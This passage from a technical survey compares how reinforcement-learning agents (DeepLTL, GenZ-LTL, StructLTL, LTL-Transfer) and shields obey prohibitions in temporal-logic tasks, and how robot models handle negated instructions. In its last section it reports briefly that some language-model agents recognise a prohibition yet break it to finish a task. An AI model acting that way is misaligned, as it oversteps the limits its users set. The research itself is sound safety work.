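where φ gives every assignment its own learned numbers, the sum runs over the assignments in the set, and ρ is a small network. The order of the assignments makes no difference to a sum, so {magenta}, {yellow} and {yellow}, {magenta} give the same result. The numbers for A⁺ and A⁻ sit side by side, so a hazard enters the network through different inputs from a goal. A small recurrent network then reads the pairs from the last to the first, which puts the current step at the end, where it has most influence.

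DeepLTL's value function, trained with the penalty for entering an avoid set, rates each path from the robot's current position. The agent follows the highest-rated path until the automaton changes state, then chooses again in the same way. In the example with green behind blue, the −1 penalty for entering blue lowers the rating of any path likely to lead through it.

Jackermeier and Abate's claim that DeepLTL chose yellow in their test by comparing sequences is doubtful. In the smallest automaton for the test formula, ¬blue U (green ∨ yellow) ∧ F magenta, green and yellow trigger the same transition and so belong to the same A⁺. If DeepLTL used that automaton, the value function had no separate sequences to compare, and the policy itself must have chosen yellow. GenZ-LTL and StructLTL list such alternatives separately, so the value function chooses between them.

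#### The same list in a different network

An explicit list doesn't guarantee that the network will use it well. Jackermeier and Abate replaced the recurrent network with a small Transformer and kept the rest of the model the same. Success fell only from 96% to 93% on F(blue ∨ green) ∧ F yellow ∧ F magenta, which forbids nothing, but it fell by 8 to 45 points on the five ZoneEnv formulas with a prohibition. The largest drop was on φ9, from 91% to 46%, and success on φ10 fell from 90% to 74%.

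The loss is concentrated on formulas with avoid clauses, although both networks received the same sets. Some of the extra failures may be timeouts, because the Transformer version was also slower. On φ9, its successful runs averaged 438 steps, compared with 300 for the other network.

The list is most useful when the task is large. DeepLTL and RAD-embeddings, which condenses the automaton into a single vector, had similar success rates on six ZoneEnv formulas with automata of four to eight states. With automata of 15 and 19 states, DeepLTL succeeded in 92% and 94% of runs and RAD-embeddings in 65% and 66%, though the RAD-embeddings figures varied by about 30 points between seeds.

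DeepLTL has more trouble with many hazards at once than with a complicated formula. In LetterWorld, it succeeded in 98% of runs on a formula whose automaton has 656 states, but in only 82% on ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g). The second formula forbids ten of the 49 squares, and training never put more than three assignments in an avoid set. The forbidden letters rarely make the task impossible, because the chance that all four neighbours of a given square are forbidden is about one in a thousand. Nearly all the failures must therefore come from the agent. The success rates don't separate violations from timeouts.

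### When the list includes harmless detours

DeepLTL's A⁻ can contain harmless events as well as ones that violate the formula. Under F blue ∧ F green ∧ G¬magenta, an agent that has chosen to visit blue first has both green and magenta in A⁻, even though entering green would complete half of the task. The policy can't tell that only magenta is harmful, because entering either one in training would have ended the episode with a reward of −1. In a crowded layout, it might pass close to magenta to avoid green.

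Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding everything in A⁻ could restrict the policy too much, so they added a rule that removes some assignments at test time. Suppose an assignment would move the automaton to state q′. It stays on the list only if

(value of the chosen path) − (value of the best path from q′) ≥ λ,

with λ = 0.4 in all their experiments. In the example, green leads to a state from which the task is at least as easy as before, so the difference is small or negative and green comes off the list. Magenta leads to a dead end that has no paths to rate. The rule protects the agent only if the program treats such a state as the worst possible outcome.

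Between these extremes, the rule can remove prohibitions that the author of the formula cared about. In φ3, ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))), a step on c after b sends the automaton back to its start. DeepLTL takes about 12 steps to complete the formula, so the value of starting again is about 0.94^12 ≈ 0.48. If eight steps remain after b, the value of staying on the path is about 0.94^8 ≈ 0.61. The difference of 0.13 is well below the threshold of 0.4, so by this estimate the rule deletes c from the list.

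The formula allows the agent to start again, so this isn't an error in the logic. But if the agent then walks over c, it hasn't overlooked a prohibition, because its list no longer contained one.

Discounting makes deletions more likely in longer tasks. A path that takes t more steps can't be worth more than γ^t, which falls below 0.4 at 15 steps in LetterWorld and at 458 in ZoneEnv. When the remaining path is at least that long, the rule deletes every assignment that leaves the agent with some path worth zero or more, however much progress the assignment destroys.

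#### If the value estimate is wrong

The rule also depends on a learned estimate of each path's value. Suppose the chosen path is really worth 0.7 and the best path after a mishap is worth only 0.2. The difference is 0.5, and the mishap stays on the list. If the network overrates the second path by 0.15, the difference shrinks to 0.35 and the agent stops avoiding the mishap, even though it would greatly reduce the agent's chances. The opposite error leaves a harmless zone on the list, and the agent takes an unnecessary detour.

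Errors of this kind are plausible. Guo and colleagues tested ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) in ZoneEnv, where no place is both blue and green. They put the blue and green zones closer to the robot than magenta. The learned value functions usually ranked the impossible goal first, and the older agents, including DeepLTL, got stuck pursuing it. GenZ-LTL escaped only because it switches to another goal after a time limit. DeepLTL's estimates must also cover sequences longer than those in its training, which had at most two steps in ZoneEnv and three in LetterWorld.

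Jackermeier and Abate report no results for other values of λ, so the effect of the rule on violations is unknown. Later agents don't use the rule. GenZ-LTL lists only assignments that lead off every accepting path, which keeps harmless detours off the list. In StructLTL, Jackermeier and colleagues include assignments that lead to a dead end or back to an earlier state on the path. This definition would keep c on the list in φ3, provided the program still counts the start state as part of the path after the agent has left it. Both definitions depend only on the automaton, so a bad value estimate can't remove a prohibition.

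### Relabelling what the sensors detect

Even a correct list is hard to learn from if it can take many forms, because the policy would have to learn how to act for each combination of subgoal and surroundings. Guo and colleagues calculate that encoding one subgoal directly takes |AP| + 2^|AP| bits, with one bit for each proposition that could be the goal and one for each assignment that could be forbidden. That is 20 bits for ZoneEnv's four colours and 4,108 for LetterWorld's twelve letters.

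GenZ-LTL avoids this with a step called observation reduction. The robot in ZoneEnv has a separate set of lidar readings for each colour. Before the policy receives them, a program replaces them with two sets, one for whatever the robot must reach and one for whatever it must avoid. If several colours are forbidden, the program takes the shortest distance in each direction. At the start of φ10, for example, the robot must reach blue while avoiding magenta and yellow. If magenta is 1.2 metres away in some direction and yellow is 0.7 metres away in the same direction, the avoid reading for that direction is 0.7. The reach readings come from blue, and the green readings are dropped. Once the robot has touched blue, the reach readings come from green and nothing is left to avoid.

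In LetterWorld, the program handles all the logic and marks every square as "reach", "avoid" or neutral before the policy receives any input. The policy's task is always to reach one kind of square without touching another. Its input never includes a letter, a colour or a "not", so the failure in the 3D room, where "not" worked only with nouns the agent had practised, can't occur.

This lets GenZ-LTL handle colours that were absent from training. When Guo and colleagues increased the number of colours in the environment from four to ten, on formulas with three nested prohibitions that each covered two colours, the success rate fell from 96% to 93% and the violation rate stayed between 2% and 3%. The other agents have a fixed code for each colour, so they would need retraining even if red replaced blue.

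The method rests on strong assumptions:

- The observation must split into a part that has nothing to do with the propositions, such as the robot's own speed, and a separate part for each assignment.
- These separate parts must all have the same form, up to a known transformation such as a rotated sensor.
- Someone must supply a rule for merging several hazards into one reading, like the shortest distance for lidar.

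Coloured zones and lidar satisfy all three. A prohibition on speeding would not, because a speedometer reading can't be merged with a distance. Guo and colleagues call generalisation to such propositions an open problem. They suggest that a self-driving car could use image recognition to mark pedestrians and other cars as "avoid", but safety would then depend on the recognition software, whose mistakes the policy could not detect.

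The relabelling also hides currently neutral zones from the policy, even if those zones matter for a later step or change the environment when the robot enters them.

### Writing each step as a Boolean formula

StructLTL keeps the names of the propositions but describes each step more compactly than DeepLTL. DeepLTL lists assignments one by one and learns a separate vector for each, which is manageable when only one proposition can be true at a time. StructLTL replaces each reach set and avoid set with the shortest equivalent formula, such as a ∧ ¬c, which it finds with a standard procedure for simplifying digital circuits.

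The network follows the structure of the formula. Every proposition has its own learned numbers, and a single learned transformation Π, the same for all propositions, stands for "not". For a ∧ ¬c the network computes

z = f_∨( f_∧( e_a + Π(e_c) ) ),

where e_a and e_c are the numbers for a and c, and f_∧ and f_∨ are small networks for "and" and "or". Since Π is the same whatever it applies to, the network has no separate entry for "not c" to memorise. An attention mechanism then adjusts the description of the current step according to the steps that follow.

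A prohibition doesn't necessarily use Π, though. For ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U blue, the formula for what to avoid is magenta ∨ yellow, and its position marks it as a prohibition. Where zones don't overlap, as in ZoneEnv, the program needs "not" only for tasks such as staying inside a zone, where the agent must avoid leaving it. StructLTL's treatment of negation therefore can't explain much of its success on ordinary avoid clauses in ZoneEnv.

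#### Ordinary avoid clauses

Jackermeier and colleagues tested StructLTL in a variant called ZoneEnv-NM, where the green zones vanish for the rest of the episode once the robot enters a purple zone. Four of their formulas are φ9 to φ12 with blue changed to red and magenta to purple. The table shows success rates over ten seeds with 512 runs each.

| | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL without relabelling | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
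|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ9 | 18% | 87% | 81% | 92% | 93% |
| φ10 | 51% | 85% | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| φ11 | 75% | 94% | 93% | 99% | 98% |
| φ12 | 91% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

These results are stronger evidence for GenZ-LTL than its earlier lead over DeepLTL, which came from tests by GenZ-LTL's own developers. The team that ran these tests includes both DeepLTL authors, and it still found GenZ-LTL ahead on all four formulas. StructLTL matches GenZ-LTL without special sensors, but its successful runs are slower, taking 157 steps on φ10 compared with GenZ-LTL's 126.

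Without the relabelling, GenZ-LTL does no better than DeepLTL overall. This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' test with a forbidden zone in the way, where the same version obeyed prohibitions better than DeepLTL. Both results could hold if this version's constrained training prevents violations but its harder learning problem leaves more runs unfinished. The success rates here can't confirm this. Jackermeier and colleagues plot violation rates during training, and sensibly include only tasks that a run can violate. However, their only summary of the comparison is that StructLTL's rates are generally lower.

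#### When "not" is part of what to avoid

StructLTL's formulas matter more in the second environment, a warehouse where a robot carries crates and vases between regions. Several propositions are often true at once there, such as "carrying a crate" and "in region B". GenZ-LTL's relabelling doesn't work in this environment, so GenZ-LTL ran without it.

| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL without relabelling | StructLTL |
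|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of region A and the doorway until in region B with a vase | 95% | 84% | 95% |
| Carry nothing until in region A, then visit the doorway and region B | 88% | 93% | 80% |
| Take a crate to region B without putting it down on the way, and leave it there | 67% | 6% | 95% |

The first two tasks begin with an ordinary avoid clause, and StructLTL has no advantage on them. In the third, the robot has to avoid no longer holding the crate, so the event to avoid is itself a negation. StructLTL has a large lead there, as expected from its design. But the task also requires the robot to pick up, carry and release an object in the right place, so the lead may partly reflect better handling of combined goals.

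Jackermeier and colleagues also tested whether the agents could handle new combinations of propositions. They trained the agents on at most two propositions joined by "and", and tested them on three. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs on six such tasks, and DeepLTL in 4% to 78%. These results are evidence about "and", but the researchers don't report a corresponding test for "not", with some propositions never negated in training. That test would show whether the shared Π solves the problem that the agent in the 3D room had.

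The choice of formula encoder again makes a large difference. In a 2025 version of the work, Jackermeier and colleagues used a graph network and tested it in ChessWorld, where a king has to reach or avoid squares that particular black pieces occupy or attack. Across seven sets of finite tasks, its success rate ranged from one percentage point below DeepLTL's to 14 points above. In the warehouse, a graph network learned quickly at first but did not sustain its performance as training continued, while the encoder with separate parts for "and", "or" and "not" remained stable.

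### Failures that look like ignoring ¬red

Some of the widest gaps between the three agents are on two formulas that contain ¬red. They come from a ZoneEnv-NM experiment with four formulas, and the other two have no negation. In all four, the robot must not enter purple while it still needs green, because doing so removes the green zones.

This rule does not appear in any of the formulas. Purple is a valid goal in all four, so it belongs in the reach set, and an agent that considers only the current subgoal has no reason to leave it until last. GenZ-LTL picks whichever goal looks best from the robot's position. Because the zones are placed at random, that should be purple about half the time. If so, one can predict GenZ-LTL's success rate by counting the points at which it must choose between purple and the correct next goal.

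| Formula | Choices involving purple | Predicted from coin flips | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F purple ∧ F green | 1 | 50% | 51% | 90% | 95% |
| F((purple ∨ red) ∧ F green) | 1 | 50% | 49% | 77% | 95% |
| ¬red U (yellow ∧ F green) ∧ F purple | 2 | 25% | 25% | 58% | 84% |
| F purple ∧ F(red ∧ F(yellow ∧ (¬red U green))) | 3 | 12.5% | 13% | 47% | 81% |

The coin-flip prediction fits all four of GenZ-LTL's results to within about a point without using ¬red. The same reasoning works fairly well for DeepLTL. If DeepLTL makes the right choice 77% of the time, it should succeed in 59% of runs with two choices and 46% with three, close to the measured 58% and 47%. This agreement is weaker evidence, because the confidence intervals for DeepLTL's last three formulas extend more than 20 points on either side. For StructLTL, a rate of about 93% per choice predicts success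 in 86% of runs with two choices and 80% with three.

Jackermeier and colleagues report only success rates for this experiment, but the formulas partly determine how runs could fail. In the last formula, ¬red U green is inside an "eventually", so no run can permanently violate the formula. Every failure on it was therefore logically an unfinished run, even if the green zones had vanished and the robot could never have finished. The third formula has a bad prefix, a visit to red before yellow, so some of its failures may be violations. GenZ-LTL can't have many violations on this formula, because the choice of purple already accounts for nearly all of its failures.

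The paper presents the experiment as a test of planning several steps ahead, and the results support this. StructLTL attends to later steps, so it can learn that purple is a bad choice while green is still to come. GenZ-LTL's results of 13% and 25% show that an event can ruin a task without ever appearing in an avoid set, because the program builds that set from the formula alone and the danger comes from the environment. These results are not evidence that GenZ-LTL ignores prohibitions.

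## Experiments that treat avoidance as a constraint or enforce it at run time

Even with a correct list of hazards, designers must decide how much reward a policy should give up to avoid them. DeepLTL sets this trade-off in training with a penalty of −1 for a violation. GenZ-LTL replaces that penalty with a constraint during training. Other methods add a run-time check that blocks forbidden actions or refuses to start a task that the agent has no safe way to do.

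### GenZ-LTL's constrained training

Guo and colleagues train GenZ-LTL on one subgoal at a time. Entering the avoid set ends the episode, as in DeepLTL's training. At every step the agent receives a reward r, which is 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and a safety signal h, which is 1 inside the avoid set and −1 elsewhere.

The agent learns a separate value function for each signal. V_r(s) is the usual expected discounted reward from state s. V_h(s) is the highest value h takes from s onward, so it measures the worst violation ahead. A violation therefore counts equally whether it is one step or five hundred steps away, whereas discounting shrinks a distant −1 penalty.

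Some starting positions are hopeless, for example when the robot is already sliding into a forbidden zone. Guo and colleagues call a state feasible if at least one policy can avoid a violation from there, and write S_f for the set of feasible states. Their ideal objective, averaged over starting states and subgoals, is

maximise E[ V_r(s) · 1(s ∈ S_f) − V_h(s) · 1(s ∉ S_f) ]

subject to V_h(s) ≤ 0 for every feasible starting state s.

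The symbol 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. From a feasible start, the agent should earn as much reward as it can without a violation, while from an infeasible start it should ignore the reward and keep V_h as low as possible.

Nobody knows S_f before training, so Guo and colleagues optimise a substitute. In outline, leaving out the terms that keep each update small, it is

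min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies of E[ V_r(s) − λ(s) · V_h(s) ].

The multiplier λ(s) sets the penalty for danger in state s, and a small network learns it while the policy trains. Training raises λ where V_h is above zero and lowers it where V_h is below zero.

In the earlier two-route example, the penalty needed to limit the risk depended on how many steps the shortcut saved, so no fixed penalty suits every layout. A multiplier that varies by state avoids this problem because it can be high at the edge of a forbidden zone and close to zero on open floor. Standing still meets the constraint but earns no reward, so any safe progress towards the goal is better.

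### A constraint that holds on average

The ideal objective requires V_h ≤ 0 from every feasible start. Guo and colleagues optimise a version that requires it only on average over the states and subgoals the agent meets in training, so safe states can offset dangerous ones. Making the multiplier depend on the state corrects some of this, but the network that computes the multiplier has to generalise between states and can output too low a value in an unusual layout.

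The threshold of zero is also lenient. Guo and colleagues fit V_h by minimising squared error, which teaches a network the average outcome. If a run from some state ends in a violation with probability p, the average of +1 and −1 is

V_h = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is below zero whenever p is below 50%. On this reading, a policy could satisfy the trained constraint while violating nearly half of its subgoals. GenZ-LTL violates far fewer, probably because the agent also loses the +1 for a subgoal it violates, and because the constraint applies throughout the run, including right beside a zone, where a wrong turn can push p above 50%.

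Some violations remain, as the benchmark runs showed, especially with the four-legged robot and on the endless task ψ4.

### Choosing the next subgoal

When the automaton offers several subgoals, GenZ-LTL picks the one with the highest value of

V_r − λV_h,

calculated from the robot's current position. Suppose green is 100 steps away with a 10% risk of a violation, and yellow is 250 steps away with no risk. Using the formula above and γ = 0.998, green has V_r ≈ 0.74 and V_h = −0.8, while yellow has V_r ≈ 0.61 and V_h = −1. If λ is the same for both, the agent chooses yellow when λ is above about 0.65 and green when it is lower.

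In a well-trained agent, λ should be close to zero for both goals because both meet the constraint comfortably, so the agent would accept the 10% risk. The rule therefore guards best against goals that are more likely than not to end in a violation. It can even favour the riskier goal. When V_h is negative, the term −λV_h is a bonus that grows with λ, so if λ were 0.5 for green and 0.1 for yellow, green would score 1.14 and yellow 0.71.

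### A forbidden zone in the way

To rule out avoidance by luck, Guo and colleagues ran a test with one zone per colour and the forbidden zone between the robot and its goal. For ¬magenta U blue, a robot that drives straight to blue crosses the magenta zone and breaks the formula.

One experiment compared DeepLTL with the full GenZ-LTL and with a reduced version that doesn't relabel sensor readings. The reduced version obeyed the avoid clause better than DeepLTL, and the full version did better still.

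The two GenZ-LTL agents differ only in what the policy receives as input, so the gap between them measures the benefit of relabelling. The gap between the reduced version and DeepLTL is harder to interpret because the two agents trained on different tasks, which could affect how well each one steers. Their networks are similar, since Guo and colleagues adapted DeepLTL's code and kept the same size of policy network. The ability to plan ahead can't matter during the test either, because each formula has a single goal and a single prohibition. A fourth agent, identical to the reduced version but with a −1 penalty in place of the constraint, would have isolated the constraint's effect.

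### Larger zones, more zones and longer formulas

Guo and colleagues also varied how much of the plane was forbidden, using formulas such as (¬blue ∧ ¬green) U yellow. They tested five zone sizes from 0.2 to 0.6 (default 0.4) and one to five zones per forbidden colour (default two). They did not change the number of goal zones, because extra goals would have made the task easier.

At the largest size, each zone covers 2.25 times its usual area. With five zones per colour, the robot faces ten hazards instead of four, which makes the forbidden area 2.5 times as large as usual. GenZ-LTL, which had trained on the default layouts, kept its lead over the other agents but did worse as zones covered more of the plane, so the constraint doesn't keep violations at a fixed level.

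Another test used longer formulas, with five goals in a row and two forbidden colours on the way to each, and gave the agents twice the usual time. GenZ-LTL's violation rate stayed near zero, lower than the other agents' rates. As with φ3, this count can miss violations of the inner clauses. GenZ-LTL also beat DeepLTL on both measures when the agents could see only half of the environment, and when coloured zones overlapped.

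In LetterWorld, sampling moves from the policy's probabilities raised DeepLTL's violation rate, but Guo and colleagues report that GenZ-LTL performed consistently with or without sampling. This suggests that GenZ-LTL gives forbidden moves very little probability, whereas DeepLTL often makes the safe move the most likely one but still leaves forbidden moves likely enough to be sampled.

### What safety costs in steps

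GenZ-LTL's runs on φ9 to φ12 are longer than DeepLTL's (255 steps against 220), and the gap is between 14% and 17% on every formula. Detours around forbidden zones would probably make the gap less even, since the robot can often drive straight to yellow on φ12. GenZ-LTL may also drive more cautiously in general, or choose less direct sequences of goals.

Part of the gap could come from counting only successful runs. GenZ-LTL succeeds in some layouts where DeepLTL fails, and these may take longer. But this can't easily explain the whole gap, because if GenZ-LTL were as fast as DeepLTL wherever DeepLTL succeeds, its additional successes would have to average about 560 steps on φ10 and about 760 on φ12.

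On the harder formulas φ13 to φ16, GenZ-LTL is faster than DeepLTL, taking 409 steps against 505. Guo and colleagues attribute DeepLTL's weaker results there to sequences longer than any it was trained on. GenZ-LTL is also slightly faster in LetterWorld, where it almost never breaks a formula. Better avoidance therefore measurably slows the agent only on the four shorter ZoneEnv formulas.

Handling one subgoal at a time has another cost, which is that the agent can commit itself to a dead end. Take the formula

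(¬b U (a ∧ F c)) ∨ (¬a U (b ∧ F d)).

The agent may visit a before b and then go to c, or visit b before a and then go to d. Suppose a is nearer than b, but a wall surrounds c. GenZ-LTL goes to a, which permanently rules out the second option, so it can never finish.

GenZ-LTL limits the time spent on each subgoal, based on the longest time a subgoal took at the end of training. The limit doesn't help here because the agent has no other subgoal to switch to, so the agent reports failure even though the formula was satisfiable at the start. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that an agent allowed to reset in the same environment could try each sequence in turn.

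### Shields

A constraint in training makes violations rarer, but the policy can still choose a dangerous action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) instead compute a shield, a program that blocks dangerous actions. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions (an action mask) before it chooses, or replace a dangerous action with a safe one afterward.

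Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but six litres could flow in before it may close again, so the tank could reach 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

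Alshiekh and colleagues find such limits by combining an automaton for the safety rule with a simplified model of the environment and treating the result as a game. The agent chooses actions, and an opponent chooses the worst outcome the model allows. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can always stay safe. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome lies in this region. The game for the tank example has 602 states.

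If the model is correct, the method guarantees that a shield that starts in the winning region always has at least one action to offer, because each winning state has an action that leads to another winning state. It also guarantees that the shield forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could turn that action into a violation. These guarantees no longer hold if the real environment does something the model rules out.

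A shield of this kind enforces only the safety part of a formula. For ¬yellow U blue, it keeps the robot out of yellow until it reaches blue, but it doesn't make the robot go to blue. For F(a ∧ (¬b U c)), it would block nothing, because no finite run can violate that formula. A user who wants the agent to stay off b would have to build the shield from the automaton's current avoid set.

A shield would be easy to add in LetterWorld because moves have predictable results, so a mask could block every step onto a currently forbidden letter. The agent would have no safe move only on a square with forbidden letters on all four sides. From any other square, it could at least step back and forth. Such a mask would turn most of DeepLTL's violations there into successes or unfinished runs. In ZoneEnv the robot has momentum, so a shield would need a model of the robot's motion to start turning it in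 time.

### Shields for rules that arrive at run time

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield for one rule before the agent starts, so an unseen formula would need a new shield. More recently, researchers have tried to avoid solving the whole safety game used to compute the shield again.

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) start with a list of simple rules of the form "never leave this safe set", any combination of which might apply later. They compute one shield per rule in advance. At run time, they combine the shields for the rules in force by keeping only the actions that all those shields permit.

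Combining shields can leave some states with no permitted action. For example, if the shield against magenta permits only a left turn and the shield against yellow permits only a right turn, the combined shield permits neither. The program deletes that state, then every action that might lead to it, and repeats this until each remaining state has a safe action.

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that detects obstacles only within a small square around itself. At the coarsest of three resolutions, they divided the square into 400 cells, so computing a separate shield for every possible combination of obstacles would have taken 2^400 computations. They instead prepared one simple shield per cell, which took about three minutes at this resolution and nineteen at the finest. The robot never hit an obstacle, as the method guarantees, but it sometimes got stuck.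 Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. This was up to five times faster than computing a new one, but still slow for a robot whose model advances in steps of a tenth of a second.

Each new view can reveal obstacles, so the robot might end up somewhere the new shield permits no action. To prevent this, the program treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle. If the new shield fails, the program keeps using the old one, which remains safe as long as obstacles don't move.

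That fallback wouldn't carry over directly to prohibitions that begin partway through a formula. Under F blue ∧ G(blue ⇒ G¬green), green becomes forbidden once the robot has touched blue. A robot that enters blue at speed with green just beyond may be unable to stop, because the shield active before it reached blue would not have slowed it down to avoid green. Solving the game on the whole automaton, as Alshiekh and colleagues do, would account for the later prohibition.

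Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, come closer to shielding arbitrary LTL formulas, because their shield also enforces goals. It stores a compact description of many winning strategies. The learned policy supplies a probability for each action, and the shield shifts these probabilities towards actions that make progress on the formula. The user can adjust the strength of this shift during the run. For example, a robot could head straight for the charger when its battery is low and otherwise follow its learned policy closely.

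In the grid demonstration, a user can add walls and places to visit while the robot is moving, and the program recomputes the shield. The method requires knowing where each move can lead, but not how likely each outcome is. That is still more knowledge of the environment than the LTL agents have, since they learn the effects of their actions by trial and error.

Some researchers relax the guarantee to make shields easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically from a grid environment and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Any threshold above zero permits some violations. *RECREG* (2026) estimates the model from the agent's experience instead of requiring one in advance, so its guarantees are statistical.

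*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) describes a method that ranks action sequences without blocking any. A robot policy proposes several short sequences, a learned model predicts which propositions each would change, and the automaton turns these predictions into scores. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, even if every proposal leads into a forbidden zone, unless a separate safety step intervenes.

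These papers test their methods on other tasks, so their results don't compare directly with the violation rates in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv.

### Refusing a task: what LTL-Transfer guarantees

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) handles unseen formulas by reusing only skills that pass a logical check. It trains policies on a set of formulas and splits those policies into skills, each labelled with the condition that holds while the skill runs (e₁) and the condition that holds when it ends (e₂).

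Suppose the new task is F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe), which requires the agent to collect an axe before it touches wood. The agent has a skill from the task F axe, with e₁ = ¬axe and e₂ = axe. Touching wood without an axe (wood ∧ ¬axe) breaks the new formula at its first stage. This event is compatible with e₁, because the old task didn't require the agent to avoid wood. The program therefore rejects the skill, even if its usual route avoids wood. It would accept a skill learned with e₁ = ¬wood ∧ ¬axe.

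Liu and colleagues use a strict and a relaxed version of this check. The strict version requires every situation covered by the skill's labels to fit the new task. The relaxed version requires only some overlap, but still rejects any skill whose labels are compatible with breaking the formula. The relaxed version accepts more skills and succeeds more often.

After training on 50 formulas, the LTL-Transfer agent completed over 90% of 500 unseen tasks on 19-by-19 grids and never permanently violated a formula. LTL2Action violated formulas about as often as an agent moving at random. The comparison favors LTL-Transfer, because Liu and colleagues trained LTL2Action on the same 50 formulas, whereas its designers intended it to train on a new random formula in every episode.

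LTL-Transfer guarantees that a run has satisfied the formula if the program reports success. Its guarantee against violations is narrower than its perfect record suggests, because it checks only the condition during a skill and the skill's intended ending. A skill that reaches its intended ending in 80% of attempts might end the other 20% with an unchecked event. On these grids, each move always has the same result, so trial runs from every square show where each skill leads. The agent therefore needs a fixed map to practise on, unlike the agents in LetterWorld, where the letters move in every episode.

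Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a four-legged robot that fetched a book and a juice bottle. Using skills from two training tasks, it completed eight new delivery tasks. It aborted two others, which contained new prohibitions, because it had no suitable skills for them.

### When no safe action exists

The methods differ in what they need to know and in what they do when they run out of safe options.

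| Method | What it needs besides the labelling function | What a new formula requires | If no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | practice in similar layouts | nothing | acts anyway, after training to keep violations unlikely |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | a cautious model of the environment | solving a new game | can't happen from a winning start if the model is right |
| Corsi and colleagues | a model of motion and a list of possible safe sets | combining stored shields, for "never" rules only | reports failure at the start, or later keeps the old shield |
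| Anand and colleagues | a graph of possible moves | recomputing the shield | no guarantee outside the winning region |
| Liu and colleagues | trial runs from every state of the map | searching the stored skills | aborts |

All of these methods depend on correct labels. Jackermeier and colleagues list this as a limitation of StructLTL and of earlier LTL agents. It also applies to shields, because if the labelling function misses a yellow zone, the shield won't stop the robot from driving into it.

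Aborting is safe on Liu and colleagues' grids because an agent that stands still breaks no rule. A moving vehicle needs a different fallback. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses the example of a train, for which braking is always permitted. The shield must then forbid acceleration while there is still enough track left to stop. *RECREG* learns a backup policy that maximises the probability of staying safe and replaces the main policy's action when the risk is too high.

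## Prohibitions given in ordinary language to robots and software agents

People usually use ordinary language to tell robots and software agents what not to do. These systems also do forbidden things, but the causes seem to differ. Robots trained only on affirmative instructions tend to go straight for the object the instruction excludes. Agents built on large language models usually recognize a prohibition, but some break it anyway to finish the task.

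### Robots that pick up the excluded object

*Tell Robot What Not to Do* tests vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The paper's benchmark, NegaBench, has ten simulated scenes for a two-armed robot, two for each of five kinds of negation. An instruction can exclude an object ("any food except the chips"), an attribute ("not red"), one end of a comparison ("not the nearest one"), a destination, or several of these at once. Each scene also has matching affirmative instructions. A run succeeds only if the robot completes the task and respects every exclusion.

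| Training | Instructions tested | GR00T | π₀ | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative only | affirmative | 71.09% | 68.20% | 92.77% |
| Affirmative only | negated | 1.05% | 15.40% | 2.60% |
| Affirmative and negated demonstrations | negated | 68.85% | 71.25% | 88.60% |
| Affirmative, then NegaAlign | negated | 57.75% | 63.30% | 88.45% |

The first row shows that the robots could make the required movements. Guessing would have done far better than the results in the second row. In one scene with three foods, each negated instruction excludes only one. A robot with π₀.₅'s handling skill that picked a food at random would succeed about 63% of the time, but π₀.₅ succeeded in 5% of runs. It evidently chose the food named in the instruction, much as Hill and colleagues' agent did after practising "not" with six words.

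Training on negated demonstrations largely solves the problem, but for π₀.₅ it took about 180 hours. The paper's own method, NegaAlign, took under five hours and needed no new demonstrations. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers pair each negated instruction with an affirmative one that satisfies it and another that describes the excluded behaviour. "Pick up the drink that is not red" goes with "the drink that is green" and "the drink that is red".
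2. Small added layers shift the network's internal representation of the negated instruction towards that of the satisfying one. A learned gate turns this shift off for affirmative instructions.
3. A frozen copy of the network processes the same image with the satisfying instruction and with the excluded one. The parts of the image whose representations differ most are the parts that matter, and training pulls the adapted network towards the satisfying version there.

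This training changes only the added layers. Without the third step, π₀.₅'s success on negated instructions falls to 21.35%. The researchers found that the instruction affects the arm mainly by changing how the network represents the image, so correcting only the text representation does little. When they replaced the gated layers with ungated ones, success on negated instructions stayed at 86.65%, but success on affirmative instructions dropped to 40.52%.

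A simpler approach is to have another model rewrite "not red" as "green" before the robot acts. With a small vision-language model of two billion parameters as the rewriter, π₀.₅ followed 55.70% of negated instructions. The rewriter sometimes lost the exclusion, turning "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate", and it copied one instruction about dumbbells unchanged. It also rewrote affirmative instructions, and success on those fell to 71.58%. On attributes such as "not red", rewriting reached 94%, almost the same as NegaAlign, so a more capable rewriter might close much of the gap.

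The 13 negated instructions used to test NegaAlign are the same ones the researchers used to adapt the network, so its 88.45% is not a zero-shot result. The network may have learned 13 synonyms, with "the drink that is not red" as another name for the green drink. León and colleagues suspected the same of their overfitted network. A test with new combinations of "not" and a noun would show whether the network had learned negation, but the paper doesn't report one.

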